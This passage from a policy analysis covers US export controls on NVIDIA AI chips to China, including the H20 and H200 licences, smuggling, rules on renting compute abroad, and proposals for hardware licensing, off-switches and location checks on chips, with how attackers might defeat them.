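The Geekbench result reflects little of this second cut. The H20 scored 29 percent below the 132-block H100, but the test measures general computing and probably makes little use of tensor cores. The 28 percent in Mujtaba's title therefore greatly understates the loss for AI training.

There is no well-known case of an owner restoring an H20's missing speed. Anyone who did so could get up to 6.7 times as much computing power from each chip, a far larger gain than in any of the GeForce cases. But, as with the H800, a company that managed it might have kept it secret, and companies could get unrestricted chips in other ways.

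### What the cap left untouched

The H20's memory is larger and faster than the H100's, so the chip is well suited to running trained models. Before mass production began, SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* estimated that the H20 would run language models more than 20 percent faster than the H100.

A simple calculation gives almost the same figure. To generate one token for one user, a chip reads each of the model's active parameters from memory and does one multiplication and one addition with it. If each parameter is one byte, that is two operations per byte. In the time it takes to read a byte, the H20 can do 74 eight-bit operations and the H100 can do 591, so both chips spend nearly all their time waiting for memory. The H20 reads 4.0 terabytes per second and the H100 reads 3.35, which makes the H20 about 19 percent faster.

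The H20's advantage disappears when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip can read a parameter once and use it for all of them. In this simplified model, the H20's computing power becomes the bottleneck at 37 users. The H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 users and is 6.7 times as fast with 300. Real programs also read a separate record of each user's conversation, and this extra memory traffic helps the H20 stay ahead with more users.

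Training is like serving many users, since the chips process thousands of tokens together. A company would need about 6.7 H20s to match one H100's computing power. At about $12,000 each, the price Mujtaba gives, they would cost about $80,000, not counting the extra servers and networking. The cap therefore hinders training much more than the H800's slower links did. It does less to hinder reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model generates many answers and learns from their scores.

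### The RTX 4090 D and RTX 5090 D

For gaming cards, NVIDIA only had to get below a TPP of 4,800. The table lists NVIDIA's advertised AI speeds, which include sparsity, so the TPP calculation halves them.

| Card | Active blocks | Advertised AI speed, trillion operations per second | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 128 | 1,321 (8-bit) | 5,284 |
| RTX 4090 D | 114 | 1,177 (8-bit) | 4,708 |
| RTX 5090 | 170 | 3,352 (4-bit) | 6,704 |
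| RTX 5090 D | 170 | 2,375 (4-bit) | 4,750 |

NVIDIA disabled 14 blocks on the RTX 4090 D, most likely with fuses, as on its other gaming cards. An owner could in principle make up for the lost computing power by running the card at a 12 percent higher clock speed, if its power and clock limits allowed it. The blocks would stay disabled, and an owner could also overclock an ordinary RTX 4090. Overclocking would not put the card over the threshold, because TPP depends on the manufacturer's advertised speed. The rule also sets no limit on memory, and workshops have doubled the memory on some RTX 4090 D cards to 48 GB.

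NVIDIA took a different approach with the RTX 5090 D, which has as many active blocks as the RTX 5090 but 29 percent lower AI speed. NVIDIA thus slowed the tensor cores but not the units that matter most in games, much as it had throttled FP64 on the GTX 780. It has not said whether fuses or firmware enforce the lower speed.

According to reports around the card's launch in January 2025, it would also detect and restrict AI and mining programs, and would not work alongside other cards in the same computer. The October 2023 rule required neither restriction, since its thresholds cover a chip's peak speed and density. The reports are best treated as unconfirmed. A detector would have had the same weakness as the mining limiter.

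In August 2025, NVIDIA introduced a second version of the card with 24 GB of memory instead of 32 and a memory speed of 1,344 GB/s instead of 1,792. These cuts did not affect TPP. NVIDIA was probably responding to a new US restriction on memory speed, first applied to the H20.

### The H20 gets a licence requirement and loses its buyers

In April 2025, the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to NVIDIA's disclosure to investors, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed, its link speed or a combination of the two. TPP doesn't measure either speed, and the government began to restrict them about 18 months after adopting TPP. NVIDIA took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 chips and materials it could no longer use.

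The government reversed course within three months. In July, NVIDIA said officials had promised to grant the licences, and in August it agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

By then, the Chinese government had become the main obstacle. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain whether the H20 had back doors, hidden functions that could let someone track or disable the chip remotely. American lawmakers had recently proposed requiring advanced chips to report their location. NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors, and the regulator published no evidence of any. Chinese authorities nevertheless discouraged companies from buying the H20, and NVIDIA sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

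The regulator's suspicions may have been sincere or a pretext for favouring Chinese chip makers. Either way, a proposal to build remote restrictions into chips gave China an argument against buying a chip that was not known to have them.

### H200 sales approved, then halted

In January 2026, the United States went much further and began to consider licences for the H200 case by case. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. NVIDIA had to bring the Taiwan-made chips through the United States, which collected a 25 percent tariff. The H200's TPP is more than three times the 2023 threshold, so these sales were an exception to the cap.

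In July, a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

The US licences were for far more chips, reportedly up to 100,000 H200s per company, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported that most had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them. Beijing was holding back imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. In late August, after the first deliveries,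 Stan (2026) noted in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* that NVIDIA's forecast still included no data-centre revenue from China.

NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips and related products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, more than it had forecast. On 17 November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company was no longer shipping them. She did not say why or whether the halt was permanent.

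The reported chip totals are hard to reconcile. AsiaOne cites a report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, while several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000, each would have cost $4,000, a third of the H20's reported price. At an assumed $25,000 each, the money would have bought 96,000 chips, much closer to the total if each of the ten approved companies received about 10,000. The 600,000 figure may include chips that NVIDIA had not yet recorded as sold, or it may be wrong.

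Even the smaller figure matters, because a company with 10,000 H200s has as much computing power as one with about 67,000 H20s, and nearly five times as much as DeepSeek used for training V3.

### Smuggled chips

Chinese companies could get more computing power without unlocking an H20, by smuggling unrestricted chips into China or renting them abroad.

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence is indirect, such as press reports about individual smuggling operations. If all 140,000 chips had been H100s, they would have provided as much computing power as about 940,000 H20s.

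In July 2025, the Financial Times estimated that at least $1 billion worth of NVIDIA's restricted chips had reached China in the three months after the US tightened controls on the H20. It based this estimate on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved in the trade. The estimate leaves out deals the reporters found no evidence of, so the true figure may be higher.

Court cases give a firmer but much smaller minimum:

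- **August 2025.** Prosecutors in California charged two Chinese nationals with illegally exporting H100s and other GPUs through a company they ran.
- **November 2025.** Prosecutors in Florida charged four people over exports to China. They alleged that the group had shipped 400 A100s and had tried to send H100s and H200s.
- **December 2025.** The Justice Department announced that a company in Texas and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case about exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.
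- **March 2026.** Prosecutors in New York charged three people with diverting servers that contained restricted chips to China through a company in South-East Asia. They alleged that this company had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers.

The last case alone involves more money than the Financial Times's estimate, although prosecutors did not allege that all of those servers went to China. These cases can't show how common smuggling is, because investigators catch only some smugglers and may find large operations more easily than small ones.

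A smuggled chip is expensive and comes without the manufacturer's support, but it works at full speed and the buyer needs no special technical skill. Smuggling also becomes easier per chip in large quantities, unlike converting an RTX 4090 to 48 GB, because a single server holds eight GPUs and a shipment can contain many servers.

### Computing power rented abroad

Renting a chip avoids the risk of smuggling one. A Chinese company can send its program and data to a data centre in another country, train a model there and download the result. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public whether cloud companies should have to identify their customers, but it took another three years to restrict this kind of access directly.

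The available estimates of the rental business are rough. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports a prediction by the investment bank Jefferies that the new restrictions could cost NVIDIA $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the next year. If each chip sells for $50,000, including networking, that would be roughly 0.9 to 1.2 million chips. But Jefferies was forecasting lost sales, some of which may be unrelated to Chinese customers. The article also cites unnamed critics who attribute up to 20 percent of NVIDIA's revenue to demand linked to China, but it does not explain how they arrived at the figure.

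Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on Grace Blackwell, a more recent line of NVIDIA systems that the US does not allow China to buy. The article does not describe these signs, so the claim needs better evidence. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer interviewed for the article, thought the training might have taken place in data centres outside China. If so, renting chips there would have undermined the cap on computing power much more than any modification of an H20 could.

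The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides a total TPP of more than 12 million to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries count too.

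That threshold equals about 760 H100s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a combined TPP of about 32 million, so a company that rented a similar system abroad would exceed the threshold. Data centres that already provide this much to Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence to continue. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

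To try to stop customers from dividing up their work, the bureau adds together the computing power of data centres that share resources over a network. The rule still applies if an owner starts renting to Chinese companies after buying the chips. A Chinese company might instead rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers. This would work well for running models, since each group of chips can serve different users, but poorly for training one large model, because the groups would have to exchange results over much slower connections. Linking them closely enough to avoid this could lead the bureau to count their computing power together towards the threshold.

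## What proposals for AI chip restrictions can take from this record

An export threshold determines which chips a company may sell, but it does not control a chip after the sale. Several proposals would add a built-in limit that a government could still control wherever the chip ended up. They rely on signed firmware, expiring licences and restricted links.

### Offline licensing step by step

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and RAND, an American research organisation, described offline licensing in January 2024. Petrie then designed a minimal version that a chip maker could deliver as a firmware update, possibly even to chips it had already sold.

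Each licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles. A regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second. Once the chip has verified its firmware, it does the following:

1. It looks for a licence in its memory. It accepts one only if the signature is genuine, the licence names this chip, and the serial number is higher than any it has used before.
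2. If it finds no valid licence, it reports an error and does no calculations.
3. If it finds one, it records the serial number, so that the owner can't use the licence again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Rollback protection stops the owner from going back to firmware without the licence check. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the owner can request licences by email and copy them to the chip.

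The chip also needs a reliable record of used licences, because an owner who could reset it could reuse one licence forever. Fuses would prevent this, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used up one of 100 fuses, each would have to last about 18 days for the chip to run for five years.

Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and that a more robust version would take six months. NVIDIA's public description of the H100 suggests that the chip already has the necessary firmware checks and rollback protection, but it is unclear how much secure memory is free.

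Petrie also thought licensing would probably be simpler to build than NVIDIA's mining limiter, LHR, because the chip doesn't have to tell one kind of program from another. Miners got past LHR by changing their programs, but no change to a program can hide the passing of clock cycles. The drawback is that a licence restricts harmless work as much as dangerous work.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) writes that RAND's version would slow an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its normal performance, and that RAND compared the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product.

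### What became of Intel On Demand

Intel On Demand let customers pay to activate parts of a processor they already owned. Intel first presented the idea in 2021 as Software Defined Silicon, according to TechSpot. Byrne's *It's On Demand and Nobody Asked for It* explains that Intel disabled several features in certain models of its Sapphire Rapids server processors and could enable them after purchase. These included accelerators, which are circuits that speed up particular tasks.

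The next generation of server processors also had On Demand, but Xeon 6, the generation after that, does not, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*. Intel archived the project's public code in November 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* took this as a sign that development had ended. Ansari still called the product commercially viable in April 2026.

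Intel had tried the same idea in the early 2010s, when it sold owners of a cheap Pentium processor a code that unlocked more cache memory and a feature for running more tasks at once. TechRadar reports that the press and enthusiasts were hostile and that Intel soon dropped the service.

On Demand seems to have ended because customers disliked it, not because the technology failed. It is therefore good evidence that a chip maker can sell processors whose functions depend on a licence. It is weak evidence that the licence check would survive a serious attack, since few buyers seem to have wanted the extra features enough to pay for them. Customers who objected could also buy other processors, but they would not have that option if a government required licences for every powerful AI chip.

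### Operating licences and the Fixed Set

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a dedicated security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from running unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where required, a valid operating licence, renewed periodically by the manufacturer or a regulator. CNAS estimated that leading companies could develop adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years.

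CNAS also draws on commercial products. iPhones prevent owners from installing unauthorised apps, Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many multiplayer games use a security chip to stop cheating. But CNAS warns that companies don't usually design such products to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware.

RAND's Fixed Set would limit how many chips can work together. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe a pod of chips that can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. The A800 and H800 had slower links to every other chip, whereas the Fixed Set would leave links inside the pod at full speed.

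The outside limit could be less than 1 gigabyte per second, a figure Ansari mentions that originated in a request for comment from the Bureau of Industry and Security. That is less than a fiftieth of the speed per GPU at which DeepSeek's servers exchanged data, and that speed was already the bottleneck in training V3.

A Fixed Set still has weaknesses that the H800 did not have. O'Gara and colleagues point out that several pods could each train on different data and only occasionally exchange averaged corrections to the model. An attacker might then need to unlock only a few chips to act as bridges between the pods. Data centres also have to replace broken chips, so someone must be able to change which chips belong to a pod, and an attacker could target that process.

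Training methods that need little communication are a bigger long-term problem. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are far smaller than V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and it isn't clear whether models trained this way can keep up with the best ones.

### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

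A firmware licence check gives an attacker a single target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of independent checks, called security blocks, across the chip. Each controls a small but essential function, such as addition or data routing.

In Petrie's design, a security block starts with no allowance whenever the chip is turned on. It generates a random number and sends it to the regulator, who returns a signed licence that is valid only for that number. If the licences stop coming, the block stops its function and the chip's calculations go wrong. Petrie chose this approach because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place.

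Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would add at most 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough, because a block would also need protection against attackers who measure its power use or disturb its voltage to cause errors. Petrie also warns that a program might use only the parts of the chip that no block controls. Programs on NVIDIA's CMP 170HX mining card did something similar, recovering some speed by avoiding a slowed instruction. Petrie proposes auditing the chip's layout and making sure that several blocks control every path.

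A complete shutdown also stops any harmless programs on the same chip. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes adjustable limits on the chip's memory system instead. In simulations of an A100, cutting the main shared cache to an eighth of its size, or making it eight times slower to respond, reduced the speed of typical language model calculations by up to 80 percent. A smaller cache mainly slowed how the model reads prompts, while a slower one mainly slowed how it writes answers, so slowing both would take a combination of limits. The design assumes that attackers can't alter the chip, so the chip would still need physical protection.

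### How ready the proposals are

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to practical use. "Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| On-site inspections | Deployable now |
| Software that checks a chip's location | Near-term |
| Licence checks based on existing commercial security features | Near-term |
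| Limits on cluster size outside the chip | Near-term |
| Licence checks that could resist a state with physical access | Requires research and development |
| Usage meters and off-switches in the chip | Requires research and development |
| Remote disablement | Requires research and development; politically speculative |
| Limits on links built into the chip, as in the Fixed Set | Speculative |

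The ratings help explain why Petrie estimated six months for firmware licensing while CNAS allowed up to four years for hardened hardware. A company could probably build a licence check quickly, but one that could withstand attack by a government laboratory would take longer. Chips with a new design also take years to replace those already in use.

### Attackers with laboratories

Hobbyists, miners and repair workshops did most of the unlocking in the GPU cases. AI chip restrictions would also have to withstand large companies and governments, so the record is too favourable to the proposals. A government could defeat any type of limit that volunteers defeated in their spare time. Volunteers failed to unlock vGPU on newer GeForce cards, but that is weak evidence that a well-equipped laboratory would fail too.

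Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attackers. Companies that want to avoid costs or reporting rules would mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks. Well-funded criminal or other private groups could also use some physical attacks. Governments can open a chip and edit its circuits, but Ansari considers it implausible that they would do this to thousands of chips one by one. He worries more that they might plant a back door during design or manufacture.

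An attacker's willingness to risk being caught matters as well as their equipment. A cloud company such as Sakura Internet could lose customers and a supply contract if it were caught, while a government that openly rejects the restriction has much less to fear.

### A much larger prize

When the full LHR unlock arrived in May 2022, an RTX 3080 Ti earned about $3.50 a day, so going from half speed to full speed was worth at most $1.75 a day. An AI chip earns far more, about $48 a day at the $2 an hour DeepSeek assumed as rent for an H800. Someone who restored 10,000 such chips from 1 percent to full speed would gain about $475,000 a day before electricity and other running costs, enough to recover the cost of a $100 million attack in about seven months.

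This counts against the proposals, and would count more heavily the better they worked. Chinese companies have been able to smuggle chips or rent them abroad instead of unlocking an H20. If every new chip needed a licence, smuggled chips would stop working too, and attackers would have more reason to break the licence check. For some years, however, they could more easily buy older chips without the check. Rohlf (2024) argues that a restriction offers no protection unless every sufficiently powerful GPU has it. That is a fair description of the first few years, but it overstates the problem after that, because old chips are limited in number and become outdated.

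### Whether one break opens every chip

Applying the encoder patch to another card cost almost nothing, while each RTX 4090 converted to 48 GB needed new parts and skilled soldering. Petrie and Rohlf both want AI chip restrictions that, like the 4090's memory limit, make an attacker pay again for every chip.

Firmware licensing does not guarantee this because, as with any signed firmware, one flawed release could unlock every chip that accepts it. NVIDIA made a similar mistake when it accidentally released driver 470.05, which disabled its mining limiter. Anyone who stole a regulator's key could also produce unlimited licences. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, which would help against a stolen key but not against faulty firmware.

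The design with thousands of security blocks does much better here. The blocks in its main version store no secret that an attacker could copy from one chip and use on another, and physical attacks would require thousands of precise edits to each chip.

But as the trade in 48 GB cards shows, a cost per chip only deters attackers if it is high enough. At a rent of $48 a day, a $5,000 attack on an AI chip would pay for itself in three and a half months. Petrie's 2025 design is mainly meant to stop a secret project with about $1 billion from unlocking at least 10,000 chips. Such a project could spend up to $100,000 per chip, or almost six years' rent. Only an attacker who could not get computing power any other way would spend that much.

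### Whether NVIDIA wants the limit to hold

Many of the GPU limits were weak because their makers had little reason to strengthen them. AMD could have used fuses on the HD 6950, and NVIDIA could probably have moved its block on direct transfers into signed firmware. A manufacturer that wanted a limit to last could therefore make it stronger than these cases suggest.

A government can't assume that NVIDIA would want a restriction on its chips to be effective, since the company earns money by selling chips that work. It would have a reason to follow the rule's wording while preserving as much performance as possible, as it did with the A800. Petrie therefore recommends that outside researchers test the licensing system, and suggests requiring manufacturers to pay people who find flaws.

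Access to more customers would be a stronger incentive. In January 2024, CNAS proposed that the US government promise chip makers better access to export markets in return for security features. That December, CNAS (2024) recommended defining a set of features that would protect exported chips from new restrictions. NVIDIA might also want some of the technology for itself because, as O'Gara and colleagues note, it could help the company detect customers who breach its terms by training AI on large numbers of gaming cards.

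On balance, this difference favours the proposals, but only if the manufacturer would lose more from a broken limit than from a strict one.

### Updates that owners can't skip

GPU owners could usually keep using old software, as miners could with driver 470.05. With expiring licences, a regulator could refuse to renew a chip's licence until its owner installed the latest firmware and the chip sent a signed report to prove it. This is licensing's clearest advantage over the commercial limits.

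Refusing new licences can enforce updates only while the licence check works. An attacker who has disabled the check no longer needs new licences and can ignore every later update. Owners could also stockpile licences to delay the effect of a refusal, although a regulator could demand proof that they had used their old licences before issuing new ones.

Chips already sold are harder to restrict because their owners would have to install the licensing firmware. Petrie suggests requiring installation by law where possible, or making it a condition of warranties and easier approval for future purchases. Neither would persuade someone with a smuggled H100, who has no warranty and doesn't intend to seek approval.

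### Copy protection and sabotage

Rohlf compares these restrictions to digital rights management, the technology that stops people from copying films and games. In both cases, the device enforces a rule against its owner, who can study the device for as long as they like. Rohlf therefore thinks a restriction must be nearly perfect to have long-term value. CNAS cites the iPhone's security chip as a success, but Rohlf replies that attackers would invest far more in defeating an export control.

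The comparison is accurate about the attacker's advantages, but anyone can copy a film for free once someone has extracted it, while unlocking an AI chip does not produce more chips. A restriction can therefore still reduce the total computing power available to the few owners who evade it at great expense.

The risk of abuse may be harder to solve. Whoever controls the licences can shut down other people's data centres, as can an attacker who takes over the system. Petrie's 2025 paper concludes that destroying all the keys for making licences would permanently disable the chips. It recommends keeping backups of the keys in several places, and issuing licences that last for days so that a network failure doesn't stop the chips at once.

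These precautions protect against accidents and outsiders, but not against the regulator. A foreign government would worry that the United States could turn off its hospitals' or army's computers during a dispute, much as China's internet regulator worried about back doors in the H20. One answer is to require approval from several governments before anyone can withhold licences, but Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. Ansari adds that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for AI treaties, works with its members' consent and can't turn off their nuclear plants remotely.

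NVIDIA rejects kill switches altogether. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that NVIDIA's chips did not have them and should not, because they would be a gift to hackers and hostile actors. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in this position, since foreign customers might avoid chips that the US government could disable. But the security argument is sound, if limited, because attackers would have reason to target any mechanism that could turn off every chip.

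### Making tampering visible

Some proposals set a very high standard for security. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), published on the website of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, requires that nobody be able to bypass a chip's checks without permanently disabling the chip, even through highly sophisticated physical tampering. None of the GPU limits shows that such security is possible.

CNAS and Ansari argue that a lower standard may be enough. A chip can be tamper-evident, meaning that an attack leaves permanent traces that inspectors can look for on periodic visits. Under Ansari's version, evading the rule would have to cost companies and private groups more than following it, and governments would have to expect inspectors to discover an attack.

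This is a convincing answer where the owner lets inspectors in, for example under a treaty or as a condition of buying more chips. It doesn't help with a smuggled chip whose location nobody knows. Licensing and inspection would therefore work best together. If inspectors found that 500 chips were missing from a data centre, the regulator could stop issuing licences for those chips, and whoever had them would need to break the licence check to keep using them.

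### Chip-security bills and NVIDIA's location software

Lawmakers in Washington are focusing on locating AI chips rather than disabling them. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and would require exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with the chips.

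The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its central requirement, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), is that within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department must require a mechanism on exported chips that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The department could choose software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic inspections. The mechanism would not have to slow or stop diverted chips. Rehman objects that owners could prepare for periodic inspections by hiding evidence, and argues that inspectors should arrive at random or with very little notice. Petrie also recommends unannounced visits.

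One software method checks a chip's location by measuring how quickly it answers a message from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. The chip signs its answer with a private key, which proves that the reply came from that chip unless someone has copied the key. A slow reply doesn't prove where the chip is, but a regulator could treat it as a reason to investigate. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years.

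The chip industry has publicly opposed the bill. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said they could do the tracking (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). Foster said they had never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

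In November, senators were considering three chip-security bills, including the Chip Security Act, for the annual defence act, which Congress nearly always passes. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills to tighten restrictions on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Members of the committee wanted these bills in the defence act, but its final contents had not yet been settled.

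NVIDIA has begun to require location checks from some of its customers. In December 2025, it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. A year later, it said that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use the tool to verify the identity and location of NVIDIA products for government audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Two days after that report, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he believed people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA's chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

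The new requirement is more like NVIDIA's ban on GeForce cards in data centres than like offline licensing, because it depends on the customer's need to stay on good terms with NVIDIA. A cloud company that wants the next generation of chips will probably comply. A front company that plans to resell one shipment and disappear has little reason to comply, although its failure to report could at least alert investigators.
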